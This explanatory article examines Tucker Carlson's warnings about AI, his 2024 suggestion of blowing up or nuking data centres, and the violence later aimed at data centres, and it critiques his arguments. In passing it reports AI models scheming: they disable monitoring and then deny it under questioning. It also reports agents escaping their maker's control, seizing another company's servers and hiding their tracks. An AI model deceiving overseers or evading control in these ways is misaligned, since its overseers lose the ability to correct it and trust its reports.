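# Tucker Carlson's warnings about AI and his talk of destroying data centres

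## Who is Tucker Carlson, and how did he come to warn about AI?

Tucker Carlson (born 1969) is an American conservative broadcaster and a prominent critic of artificial intelligence on the right. He worked for CNN and MSNBC before joining Fox News in 2009, and from 2016 to April 2023 he hosted *Tucker Carlson Tonight*, a weeknight programme of commentary and interviews. Since then he has run his own video podcast, *The Tucker Carlson Show*. His warnings about AI began with the threat to truck drivers' jobs and later included the fear of machines that nobody can control. By 2026 he was talking mainly about work, human purpose, surveillance and the data centres that companies were building without asking nearby residents.

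### Career and audience

Carlson has no technical background, and he matters to the subject because of how many people hear him. In November 2018 his programme drew 2.825 million viewers and ranked third in cable news, according to Lyndon Finney of The Trucker, a trade publication. It averaged 3.03 million viewers a night in the year before his dismissal, according to *Tucker on X* (Jennings, 2023), which takes the figure from Fortune. Fox dismissed him on 24 April 2023, one week after he broadcast the first half of a long interview with Elon Musk about AI.

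His present audience is harder to measure, because YouTube views are not comparable to television ratings. His podcast topped Spotify's ranking in July 2024. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 9 per cent of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents often got news from his network. An episode about biblical giants had 1.5 million YouTube views when Amos Barshad interviewed him for the Columbia Journalism Review's *‘All I Have Is the Power to Talk and Be Heard’* (2026). Carlson told Barshad that he did not really know who watched, and that others overrated his influence, since he had failed to talk President Trump out of attacking Iran.

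That failure ended a close alliance. Carlson had campaigned for Trump in 2024 and was still visiting the White House in early 2026. When the United States joined Israel in striking Iran on 28 February 2026, he called the attack "absolutely disgusting and evil", and Trump replied that Carlson was no longer part of his movement. In April Carlson apologised to his audience for misleading them about Trump. By June he was saying there was "no chance" he would support the Republican Party in the midterm elections (Bedayn, 2026, *Tucker Carlson says he'll no longer support the Republican Party*). He now wants to help found a third party, though The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that he had no interest in running for office. The quarrel was about war and Israel, and his worries about AI predate it by almost a decade.

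### Data centres, superintelligence and alignment

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and train or run AI models. To train a model, engineers set thousands of specialised chips to work together for weeks or months, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training material well. When a user later types a question, chips in a data centre compute the answer and send it back over the network. Training and running models both use a lot of electricity and produce heat that the operator has to remove. The largest sites draw power at rates measured in gigawatts, or billions of watts. AI therefore depends on particular buildings with power lines and neighbours, and this dependence underlies both the local fights over construction and the talk of switching AI off by force.

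Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In one common account of how it might arrive, an AI that is better than people at AI research designs a more capable successor, which does the same, so machines instead of people set the pace of research. Researchers call this an "intelligence explosion". James Barrat, a documentary film-maker who had written a book on the danger, described the idea to Carlson's viewers in 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Humans must create ‘friendly’ machines as artificial intelligence gets smarter, author says*.

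Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend. This is difficult because developers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line. They test it and correct the faults they notice, but testers might miss faults in a system cleverer than they are.

Existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent loss of human control over the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, gave an extreme forecast in Time magazine in March 2023. In a passage that Skeptic quotes, he wrote that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Unemployment and biased chatbots are much smaller harms, and a person can worry about them without accepting Yudkowsky's forecast. Carlson has voiced both kinds of fear, often in the same conversation.

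### Truck drivers, 2017 and 2018

Carlson's first worry about AI was that it would work well enough to take people's jobs. By January 2017, when his Fox programme was barely two months old, he had pressed Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, and Hod Lipson, a professor of mechanical engineering, on what would happen to the millions of Americans who drive for a living. PJ Media's *Demonizing Driverless Cars* (2017) describes Ducey as largely dodging the question and Lipson as admitting he had no good answer. Carlson was careful at that stage to say he favoured technological progress.

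He soon dropped the caution. In remarks that the North State Journal reported during Trump's first term, he called the coming job losses "a social disaster waiting to happen" and asked, "What are those people going to do next, write software?" He said that Trump should ban self-driving trucks, and complained that the Obama administration had spent almost half a billion dollars on self-driving research while nobody in Washington discussed the jobs.

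The best-known version of the argument dates from late 2018, when Ben Shapiro, a conservative commentator with free-market views, interviewed Carlson about his book *Ship of Fools*. Shapiro asked whether he would restrict trucking companies' use of automation to preserve jobs. According to the transcript in Savage's *AI propaganda strikes again*, Carlson replied, "Are you joking? In a second." He said that as president he would have the Department of Transportation keep driverless trucks off the roads, because driving was the most common job for men with only a high-school education. The Manhattan Institute's *Autonomous Trucking and the Truckers* gives the same reply. The radio station WFLA (2023) quotes him as saying "Are you serious?" instead, but its account is the same in substance, and it identifies the programme as episode 26 of Shapiro's *Sunday Special*. The clip began circulating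 again on right-wing Twitter in early April 2023, days before Carlson interviewed Musk.

Free-market conservatives answered that new jobs replace old ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Don’t Ban Technology of Tomorrow to Save Jobs of Yesterday* points out that roughly 90 per cent of Americans worked on farms in 1790 and that farm labour is now about 3 per cent of the economy, yet there is no mass of unemployed farmhands. Their descendants found other work, much of it in trades that did not exist in 1790. This is hard to dispute as an account of the long run, but the change took two centuries, and Carlson was asking about men in mid-career who might lose their trade within a few years. The institute grants that some displaced workers are too old to retrain or cannot move to where the jobs are.

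Savage relays a different objection, about the number of jobs, from the technology writer Cory Doctorow. Doctorow argues that the official statistics group long-haul truckers with many other drivers, most of whom drive smaller vehicles such as delivery vans, and that a self-driving van still needs someone to carry the parcel to the door. Carlson said "driving for a living", which includes van drivers, so his claim about the most common job may still be correct. But a ban on driverless trucks would protect only the workers in that group whose whole job is driving, and he didn't estimate how many there are.

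### Machines smarter than people, 2022

Barrat's appearance in 2022 introduced a different fear. Carlson told viewers that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, "says it's developed an artificial intelligence that exceeds the capacity of human beings", and that its top scientists had declared the game over. The New American's *Will It Spell Man’s Doom When AI Starts Creating AI?* preserves the wording. Carlson was wrong. The claim that the game was over came from one DeepMind researcher's social-media post about Gato, a system that could perform hundreds of different tasks. The researcher meant that making such systems bigger would now be enough to reach human-level AI, not that anyone had reached it. Carlson's closing question was better than his introduction, and stated the alignment problem in plain English: "How do you make machines friendly, especially when they're smarter than you?"

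In June 2022 Carlson interviewed Blake Lemoine, a suspended Google engineer who had been testing the chatbot system LaMDA and had come to believe that it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. Wallace reported in *A suspended Google engineer who believes the company's AI chatbot is sentient* that Lemoine, on Carlson's programme, compared it to a child about a year old which, like any child, "has the potential to grow up to be a bad person". According to Prater (2022), a Google spokesperson said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and had found no evidence of sentience and "lots of evidence against it". Google later fired him. The interview is evidence of Carlson's interest in the subject, but it does not establish that he shared Lemoine's belief. The argument about losing control of AI does not depend on that belief, since a system without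 feelings could still act against people's wishes.

### The Musk interview, April 2023

Carlson and Musk recorded their conversation on 13 April 2023, and Fox broadcast it in two parts on 17 and 18 April. In late March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, had published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* quotes the letter, which described an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their makers could understand or reliably control. Musk signed it, as did Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. Fox News' *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson* noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with parts of the letter but thought it was the wrong way to address the issue.

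Musk had personal and commercial reasons to favour a pause. He had helped to fund and found OpenAI in 2015, had left its board in 2018, and resented its later closeness to Microsoft. Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) reports that he had incorporated a new company, X.AI Corp., on 9 March, weeks before the call for a pause. A pause would have held back the leading developer while he was setting up a competitor. But he had been giving much the same warning for years, well before he had a rival chatbot to promote.

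Musk told Carlson on air that AI was more dangerous than badly managed aircraft design or car production because "it has the potential of civilizational destruction". He gave no figure for the probability, but said it was not trivial, however small one might think it. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson AI Could ‘Absolutely’ Take Control Of Civilization* reports that when Carlson asked whether AI could really take control and "reach a point where you couldn't turn it off", Musk replied, "Yeah, absolutely."

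Carlson also pressed Musk on what exactly was frightening about AI that could write songs and college papers. Musk answered that a superintelligent system that wrote very well, and kept learning which messages convinced people, could manipulate opinion through social media. "How would we even know?" he asked, as quoted in The Daily Wire's *Elon Musk Warns Of Grave Danger That AI Could Pose To Humanity*. Such manipulation is a serious worry, but it falls short of the destruction of civilisation, and Musk did not explain how one would lead to the other.

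He wanted a regulator like the agencies that oversee aircraft and medicines. It would first study the field, then consult the industry, and finally propose rules. He wanted to start early because governments usually regulate after a disaster, which might be too late with AI. The Western Standard quotes him as saying that "AI may be in control at that point".

His other remedy was to build his own AI, "TruthGPT", as a third option alongside Microsoft and Google, which he said dominated the field. He said developers were training chatbots to be "politically correct", which he regarded as a form of lying, whereas TruthGPT would seek the truth and try to understand the universe. He argued that it would be unlikely to wipe out humans "because we are an interesting part of the universe". This argument is weak, because a curious machine might have reason to keep some humans in existence, but curiosity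 alone would not give it a reason to leave them free or treat them well.

The second evening covered elections and emergency shutdown. Halon (2023), in *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight*, reports that Musk raised the idea of blowing up "server centers" but said he was not suggesting it for now. He proposed instead that the government be able to shut off their electricity, saying "you can just cut the power". He said there should be a hardware off switch in case software commands failed, but admitted that he had no precise answer. Carlson had therefore heard both ideas, blowing up the centres and cutting their power, a year before he raised the first with Joe Rogan.

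Musk supplied most of that week's talk of catastrophe, while Carlson worried more about who would programme AI and what they would have it say. Promoting the interview on the morning show *Fox & Friends*, Carlson said that AI was "as dangerous as nuclear weapons", though the line came straight after a summary of Musk's position and may have been part of it. He said AI might break free of its makers and "turn us all into slaves", but the deeper problem, in his view, was that it would control people's understanding of reality, dishonestly and for political effect. According to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson to discuss dangers of AI*, he thought this could amount to an "attack on democracy". He also wrongly told viewers that Microsoft and Google owned ChatGPT. It belonged to OpenAI, which Microsoft backed and Google competed with.

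### Later statements

Carlson lost his Fox programme the following Monday. His main statements on AI since then have come on his own show or as a guest elsewhere:

- April 2024: On Joe Rogan's podcast, he asks why people do not blow up the data centres if AI threatens humanity.
- January 2025: He interviews the mother of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI researcher whose death officials had ruled a suicide and she calls murder, as Gizmodo's *Tucker Carlson and Sam Altman Get Dark* recounts.
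- September 2025: He interviews Altman and raises Balaji's death with him.
- 2026: He debates AI with the investor Kevin O'Leary, and on 1 July the Columbia Journalism Review publishes his claim that "half of all white-collar jobs are going away because of AI".

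## What did he say about blowing up data centres, and does the argument hold?

Carlson asked his question about the data centres on the comedian Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular in the world. The episode, number 2138, came out on 19 April 2024 and ran for more than three hours, covering UFOs and saunas as well as AI. Carlson was replying to Rogan, and his question is easy to misread without Rogan's half of the conversation.

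### The exchange with Rogan

Rogan thought people were about to produce their own successors. He said that "biological intelligent life is essentially a caterpillar" making a cocoon without knowing why, and that the cocoon would "give birth to artificial life, digital life". He believed this was much closer than most people wanted to admit. According to All Israel News' *'People will worship AI as a god,' Tucker Carlson warns*, he also said that at a certain point AI "essentially becomes a god".

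Carlson disagreed, saying that a machine might outdo the human brain but "it's still something that people created". But he did expect that "people will worship AI as a god", and thought the technology would probably escape its makers' control, so that "we will be controlled by the thing that we made".

Carlson said that if AI was bad for people, "we should strangle it in its crib, right now", and asked, "And why not just blow up the data centers? Why is that hard?" He said that if AI was going to become the threat Rogan had just described, people had "a moral obligation to murder it immediately" and need not feel guilty, because it was "not alive". He could not see why everyone was sitting back "if we really believe it will extinguish the human race".

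He also suggested that "a good use of nuclear weapons would be to hit the data centers". Rogan laughed, and Carlson replied, "No, I'm serious. Why is that crazy?" According to Mediaite's *Tucker Carlson Completely Dismisses Darwin's Theory of Evolution*, Rogan answered that it wasn't crazy for someone who thought human beings were "the end of this evolutionary chain". When Rogan began another sentence with "If evolution is real", Carlson interrupted to ask whether it was.

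Rogan and Carlson's real disagreement about AI came next, in an exchange that most of the press treated as a detour into creationism. Rogan saw humanity as one stage in a long process, and on that view a cleverer successor is the next stage. Carlson said that "God created people, you know, distinctly, and animals", so for him a machine could never be humanity's successor. He saw it as an object that "greedy, stupid, childless" software engineers in California had built and were using to "flirt with the extinction of mankind".

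Carlson was wrong to say there was no evidence at all that people descend from single-celled life. The Daily Dot's *Even Joe Rogan couldn't go along with it* points to a 2010 study in Nature by the biochemist Douglas Theobald, which found a common ancestry for all life millions of times more probable than several separate origins. But Carlson's defence of humanity doesn't depend on that claim. The theory of evolution explains how species arose but gives no one a reason to welcome the end of their own, so a convinced Darwinian can object to human extinction as strongly as Carlson does. Rogan's picture also leaves out that engineers choose to build AI, unlike caterpillars, which have no choice about making cocoons.

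### Testing the argument

Carlson was talking off the cuff, but his conclusion depends on four claims:

1. AI will wipe out or enslave humanity.
2. People must destroy such a threat at once.
3. A machine is not alive, so destroying it wrongs nothing.
4. Blowing up the data centres would destroy it.

Carlson took the prediction of extinction or slavery from Rogan, saying his "moral obligation" applied if AI was "actually going to become what you just described". Rogan had offered no evidence, only the image of a caterpillar turning into a butterfly, which involves no threat because nothing kills the caterpillar. Carlson had heard better grounds for worry from Musk a year earlier, but Musk claimed only that the chance of catastrophe was not trivial. The size of that chance matters because an attack would certainly do damage, whether or not the AI would ever have harmed anyone. Almost any amount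 of damage might be justified to prevent extinction if it were nearly inevitable. If the chance were one in a hundred, the danger would still be enormous, but there would be a strong case for trying less destructive remedies first.

The demand to act "right now" is partly reasonable, because a weak system is easier to stop than a strong one, and every year brings more AI companies and more machines to run their products on. But the need to act quickly doesn't justify using explosives. A government that believed the danger was real could order companies to stop training new models and cut off their electricity if they refused, as Musk had proposed on Carlson's programme. Carlson kept saying "we" without explaining who would destroy the data centres. This matters because a state can close a building lawfully, whereas a private citizen who blows one up is committing a serious crime.

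Technicians and guards work in data centres, some of which stand close to houses, and a nuclear weapon would kill people for miles around. Many data centres also run services unrelated to AI, including some that hospitals and banks rely on. Carlson's remark that the machine is "not alive" addresses neither these services nor the people in and around the building, who are the moral difficulty. The remark also adds little to the case for destroying the machine, because self-defence would justify destroying even a living AI if it really were about to exterminate humanity.

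Carlson weakened this point himself thirteen months later, on 20 May 2025, when his guest was Shawn Ryan, a former Navy SEAL and podcast host. Sportskeeda quotes Carlson as telling Ryan that AI was already beyond human control and was lying to the people who made it, "which suggests consciousness". Ryan doubted this, and said that humans build the systems and supply the information, which the data centres merely process. Ryan had the stronger argument, at least about consciousness. A model can produce falsehoods because its training rewarded answers that pleased the people rating them, and that doesn't require consciousness. But if Carlson believes that AI may be conscious, he can be less sure that nobody need feel bad about destroying it.

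In the same conversation he explained why switching AI off might not work. He said he had suggested this to "one of the biggest forces behind AI", whom he did not name, and pointed out that human beings run the power plants. By his account, the person replied that people could no longer be sure the machine was telling them the truth about "where its power is coming from". That is hard to take literally, since an engineer can read a meter or follow a cable without asking the AI. A more plausible worry is that a system might be running somewhere its owners don't know about, in which case bombing the known sites would not be enough.

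This is the weakest of the four claims. A trained model is a very large file of numbers. Its maker can store copies in several buildings and countries, and when a company publishes a model, anyone with enough disk space can keep a copy. Destroying a data centre destroys chips and cooling equipment but leaves the copies stored elsewhere and the engineers' knowledge of how to train another model.

The closest real-world test came in March 2026, when drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Middle East. The strikes caused "temporary outages", according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Data centre owners can also afford to rebuild. Data centre credit deals exceeded $178 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, and the Miami Herald cites a CNBC estimate that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta would together spend roughly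 $700 billion on AI in 2026.

Researchers were already developing ways to train a single model across separate sites when Carlson spoke to Rogan. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that much AI policy assumed a model lived "in one big data center". He described DiPaCo, a method for dividing a model into paths that separate groups of chips can train without bringing the whole network together. In the test he reported, the researchers used 256 such groups, each with an eighth as many devices as a conventional model of 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) had needed. The divided system matched that model's performance and took 45 per cent less time to train. The experiment was small and did not remove the need for very large sites, but it made "the data centers" a less definite target than Carlson supposed.

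Anyone planning to stop an AI by force would also have to find out where it was running, a difficulty raised by an incident in July 2026. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got out of the company's control and took over servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The public broadcaster WILL described them as coordinating without human instruction and trying to cover their tracks. Taking over another company's servers is not the same as moving a whole model onto them, so the incident does not prove that an AI could survive the destruction of the data centre it runs in.

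Destroying many large data centres at once would probably still set AI back, because the biggest training projects need huge numbers of chips in one place and manufacturers could not replace them quickly. But the delay would help only people who had a plan for using it, and Carlson offered none. He also did not explain what would stop companies in other countries from carrying on.

### Was he urging people to do it?

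Some of Carlson's words sound like incitement, and he was not simply joking. He spoke of a moral obligation, told Rogan he was serious and asked twice why the idea was hard or crazy.

The rest of the conversation suggests otherwise. Carlson made everything conditional on Rogan's own forecast and phrased the main proposal as a question. Peter Biles, in *Joe Rogan Spins Bizarre Take on Evolution and AI*, recalls that Carlson also connected AI with the debate over the atomic bomb and the wrong of using such power on civilians. Someone who holds that view can hardly have thought through a nuclear strike on northern Virginia, where many data centres stand among suburbs.

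The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* advises analysts of extremism to look beyond hostile language for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement towards action. It also warns that dismissing every hostile comment as empty would be risky. Carlson did not name a site or assign anyone a task.

Carlson was most likely pressing Rogan to take his own prediction seriously. Rogan had casually described the end of human dominance, and Carlson replied, in effect, that nobody who truly believed it would sit there chatting. This works well as a challenge to Rogan, but it is less safe to say to an audience of millions, because a listener who already believes the prediction may take the challenge as advice.

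### Yudkowsky and the rogue data centre

Before Carlson, Yudkowsky had written about destroying data centres to prevent extinction, in a March 2023 article in Time. The two proposals can sound alike in summary, but Yudkowsky proposed force only to back up an international agreement. He wanted governments to shut down all the large clusters of AI chips, set a falling limit on the computing power anyone could use for training, and track every advanced chip sold. The rules would apply to armies as well as companies, and the agreement would keep the work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at the risk of war.

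This is an extreme proposal, and a strike on a nuclear-armed country could itself kill enormous numbers of people. But it deals with several problems that Carlson did not address. Governments would carry out the strikes under rules announced beforehand, and a country could avoid attack by not building the cluster. Because the ban would be worldwide, destroying one site would not simply give a competitor the lead. The threat of airstrikes would enforce the ban, much as the threat of arrest enforces ordinary laws.

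Yudkowsky has since spoken out against violence by individuals. He argues that it would be wrong and also useless, since a lone attacker cannot halt AI development around the world and would make the treaty harder to achieve. So even someone who expects AI to cause extinction can answer Carlson's question by saying that blowing up a data centre would not prevent it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has worked on the problem for decades. Its critics dispute its forecast more often than they accuse it of not having thought about the problem. When the institute published its communications strategy in 2024, Clark congratulated it on stating its policy bluntly and called its view "a very coherent position". Carlson gave his position in a few sentences of a long conversation, so comparing it with the institute's is a little unfair to him.

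### Larry Fink's drones

Carlson returned to the subject of attacks on his own show in May 2026. Larry Fink, the chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, had said he feared that people would attack data centres with drones. Carlson pointed out that such attacks are felonies with long prison sentences. He then took Fink's fear as proof that people know AI is bad for them, reasoning that its backers would otherwise not expect anyone to attack it.

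He was right about the law. *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism*, a review by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point of fifty years of attacks on American infrastructure, covers prosecutions under a federal statute against destroying energy facilities, and the terrorism enhancements that can lengthen a sentence. His inference about Fink is much weaker. A few hostile people are enough to make an attack likely, so an investor's fear of one is little evidence of what the public thinks. Drones had also hit Amazon's sites two months earlier, and Iran had warned that other American technology companies could be next, so Fink had reason to worry about drones whatever Americans thought of AI.

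Carlson doesn't appear to have repeated or withdrawn the 2024 proposal. He has called an attack a felony, but that describes the consequences for the attacker and doesn't show whether he still thinks a real threat of extinction would justify an attack. His other complaints about data centres in 2026 were more ordinary political ones. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative broadcasters, records him accusing Trump of encouraging data centres to "abet" the surveillance of Americans.

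### Reactions, and the violence of 2026

The Rogan episode had 5 million views on YouTube within three days, but people argued about other parts of it rather than the data centres. The Daily Dot collected ridicule of Carlson's opinions on evolution and of his belief that UFOs are "spiritual phenomena". Musk, who had shared his alarm about AI on Fox, answered a post about the evolution remarks with "sigh", according to EssentiallySports. He also agreed with a post calling Carlson a "zealot", according to Mediaite. Biles, who edits a website devoted to human exceptionalism, was more troubled by Rogan's readiness to see AI replace people than by Carlson's wish to "murder" it. In April 2024 most listeners apparently thought an attack on a data centre over AI was too far-fetched to need an answer.

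Violence over AI and data centres no longer seems far-fetched. Early on 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 rounds into the front door of Ron Gibson's home while his eight-year-old son was inside. Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman, had backed a data centre, and the attacker left a note reading "No Data Centers". In another case that spring, federal prosecutors charged a Texas man, Moreno-Gama, over an attack on an AI company and its chief executive. The Justice Department said it would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed he had meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

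The Soufan Center (2026), a research group that studies political violence, found that sabotage of existing or planned data centres was the threat it saw most often online, and that direct threats against individuals were increasing. Gliha and Freeman (2026) report in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* that by September local officials were receiving threats and police were arresting residents at public meetings. Most opponents of data centres are not involved in any of this. The Miami Herald reports that hundreds of organisations in 42 states have formed to block construction, and they work mainly through hearings, petitions and lawsuits.

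Nathan Leamer, who runs the pro-industry group Build American AI, blamed the Indianapolis shooting on years of AI alarm. In The Daily Wire's *A.I. Doomers Turn Murderous*, he called it "a predictable outcome of escalated alarmism" and asked whether the movement against AI had "a limiting principle". Leamer did not name Carlson, but his reasoning resembles Carlson's challenge to Rogan, because both men treat violence as the natural result of believing the worst about AI. Yudkowsky's position is a counter-example. The note on Gibson's doorstep also doesn't mention extinction, and it fits a quarrel over a local building project at least as well.

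No public evidence appears to connect any of these attacks or threats with Carlson's remark. The Miami Herald quotes Clara Broekaert, an analyst at the Soufan Center, describing a spike in threatening talk about data centres "since early 2024". That timing is consistent with a link to Carlson, but companies were also building data centres faster in those months, which gave far more people a reason to be angry than a podcast did. Showing that he had influenced an attacker would require much more direct evidence, such as a message or manifesto that cited him.

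## What are his arguments against AI, and how well do they stand up?

Carlson made his fullest case against AI in mid-May 2026, in a podcast episode that consisted of a long monologue followed by a debate with Kevin O'Leary, the Canadian investor known from television's *Shark Tank*. O'Leary wants to build Stratos, a data centre complex with up to 9 GW of generating capacity, in the Hansel Valley, an undeveloped part of Box Elder County in northern Utah. Mediaite's *Tucker Carlson Accuses MAGA Star Kevin O’Leary of ‘Gaming’ the System* puts the cost at $100 billion, and reports that Carlson admitted to being very worried about AI and had invited O'Leary in the hope of feeling better about it.

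Carlson complained that AI takes away work people need for more than the wages, that it helps the state watch and steer its citizens, that nobody has consulted those citizens or told them what they gain, and that its makers don't deserve trust. He also objected that data centres use up electricity, water, land and tax revenue. He devoted another episode to data centres in August and returned to the subject on 30 October.

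### Work and purpose

In 2018 Carlson wanted to protect truck drivers' jobs. By 2026 he was arguing from human nature that people live to create things, so a government cheque cannot replace a job even if it pays the rent. *Tucker Carlson Goes on Wild Rant Against Data Centers* (Kaloi, 2026) quotes him as saying in October that "paying people money for not doing anything is the fastest way to destroy them". He said "we don't have to guess" about this, citing the heirs of great fortunes and families who stay on welfare for generations.

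Some of the best evidence for him comes from the early 1930s, when Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The unemployed men had all day free, yet they read less than before and walked along the main street noticeably more slowly than the women. But the villagers had lost their income as well as their work, and it is hard to say which loss caused the harm.

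Lottery winners are a cleaner test of what unearned money does, since they receive it without losing anything. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Large-prize winners were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players who had won less, and the effect did not fade. So Carlson is wrong about the effect of unearned money, but he may still be right about the effect of losing a job, because lottery winners can keep working, unlike people whose trade has disappeared. Plenty of people also create things without an employer, including parents and volunteers, and an income would leave them freer to do it. But an income can't give people the knowledge that somebody needs what they do.

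All this assumes that the jobs will go. Carlson has said that half of all white-collar jobs are going, which in the United States would mean tens of millions. The evidence from 2026 shows a much smaller effect, concentrated among the young. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, those with many tasks that AI can do, was 19 per cent below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) similarly found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen.

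Statistics Canada found no broad sign that AI had cut hiring substantially, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI. This counts against blaming AI alone, since a weak economy or high interest rates would produce the same drop.

The figures closest to Carlson's claim come from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports their estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs, and name AI only as a possible cause.

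Employment statistics describe the past, however, and AI has improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3 per cent in November 2026. Carlson's "half" is far too high as a description of what has already happened, but today's employment figures neither confirm nor rule it out as a forecast.

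### From machines to officials

When Carlson asked about blowing up data centres in 2024, he was afraid of the machines themselves. In May 2026 he still called a machine takeover possible, but said that control by ordinary officials using AI was the nearer threat. He suggested that talk of a takeover might be hiding that threat.

This partly returned to his 2023 worry about who would shape people's understanding of reality. He raised it again in September 2025, when he questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI about the moral rules built into ChatGPT. He discussed AI again in December 2025 on *All-In*, a podcast hosted by technology investors, and five months later the danger from people in power had become his leading argument.

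Carlson argues that surveillance and propaganda are making America resemble the China it claims to oppose. The history of policing partly supports him. East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 staff and even more informants to watch some 16 million people, because somebody had to read the letters and listen to the calls. AI can do much of that work, so the need for so many people, one of the practical limits on a police state, is disappearing.

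Carlson's example is Flock, a company whose cameras record the number plates of passing cars. In October he said that with enough Flock cameras and a powerful enough AI, "your consent won't be necessary". The news site 404 Media reported in 2025 that a Texas sheriff's office had searched Flock cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said the office was concerned for her safety. Whatever its motive, the office could look for one woman in many states at once without a superintelligent AI.

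America still differs from China in ways that Carlson tends to skip. Its courts can throw out evidence, its voters can remove officials, and he can call the president's war evil on his own programme and stay on air. His argument supports limits on how the government uses AI more than it supports opposing data centres. A legislature could ban the police from tracking people with AI and still let companies build data centres. Without such a ban, the police could rent computing power from existing data centres even if no new ones were built. O'Leary usually replies that America is in a computing race with China. That is a reason to have powerful AI, but it doesn't answer Carlson's question about what the government will do with it at home.

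His suggestion that warnings about takeover are a cover is weaker. Some of the loudest warnings come from people like Yudkowsky, who want governments to stop the technology and have nothing to gain from a surveillance state. The OpenAI agents that took over another company's servers in July 2026 were also a real but limited loss of control. The two dangers are connected, so someone worried about officials has reason to care about both. If alignment fails, people may lose control of AI, and if it succeeds, AI will do what its owner wants, even when the owner wants to spy on his critics.

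### Machines that lie

Carlson still takes an AI takeover seriously partly because AI systems lie, which he treats as a sign of consciousness, as he did when speaking with Shawn Ryan in 2025. To support this, he claims that animals cannot deceive. If only beings with a human kind of consciousness can lie, then a machine that lies must have that kind of consciousness too.

He is right that AI systems deceive people. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke and colleagues (2024) gave several models a goal and let them discover that their developers meant to thwart it. Some tried to switch off the monitoring, and some of those denied it when questioned afterwards.

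The claim about animals is false. *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014) describes how the fork-tailed drongo gives false alarm calls to make other animals drop their food and run for cover. When a victim stops reacting to one call, the drongo switches to another. A plover drags a wing as if it were broken to lead a predator away from its nest.

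Drongos may be conscious, as Carlson could reply, but hardly anyone thinks orchids are, and some orchids attract male wasps by imitating the scent and shape of a female. Evolution favoured the flowers that fooled wasps because the wasps spread their pollen. Training can favour misleading answers in a similar way. People have good reason to distrust what a lying AI tells them, whether or not it has any experiences.

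### Who writes the rules

Carlson made his strongest case for distrusting AI's makers in his interview with Altman. He asked who had decided what ChatGPT should treat as right and wrong. Altman said that OpenAI had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers, and that he was the person to hold accountable for the decisions. He also said that the model should roughly reflect its users' collective moral views. Carlson asked whether Altman would then accept a model that opposed gay marriage, as most Africans do.

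It was a good question, because the average of what people believe may not be right, and a company that overrides that average on some subjects is using its own judgement. Altman candidly accepted responsibility, but the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT cannot vote him out.

No developer can avoid the problem, though, because a model with no deliberate rules would still pick up moral attitudes from the text it learned from. The problem also extends beyond the liberal companies Carlson dislikes. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions, a single edit that altered what a great many people were reading. Published rules and a choice of competing chatbots make this less dangerous, and Carlson's questions were most useful as a demand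 that companies publish their rules.

O'Leary gave Carlson another reason for distrust. According to the opponents' lawsuit, O'Leary tried in at least ten media appearances to link two Utah organisations that opposed his project with the Chinese Communist Party. Fortune (2026) reports that he called them "cells" on the Fox Business programme *Mornings with Maria* and repeated the allegation on Carlson's show. On 25 June he issued a correction saying he had no evidence that China or its ruling party funded the two groups or the three people he had named. The next day the Fox Business presenter Maria Bartiromo read out the correction and added, according to Media Matters' transcript, "Fox News Media apologizes for the error."

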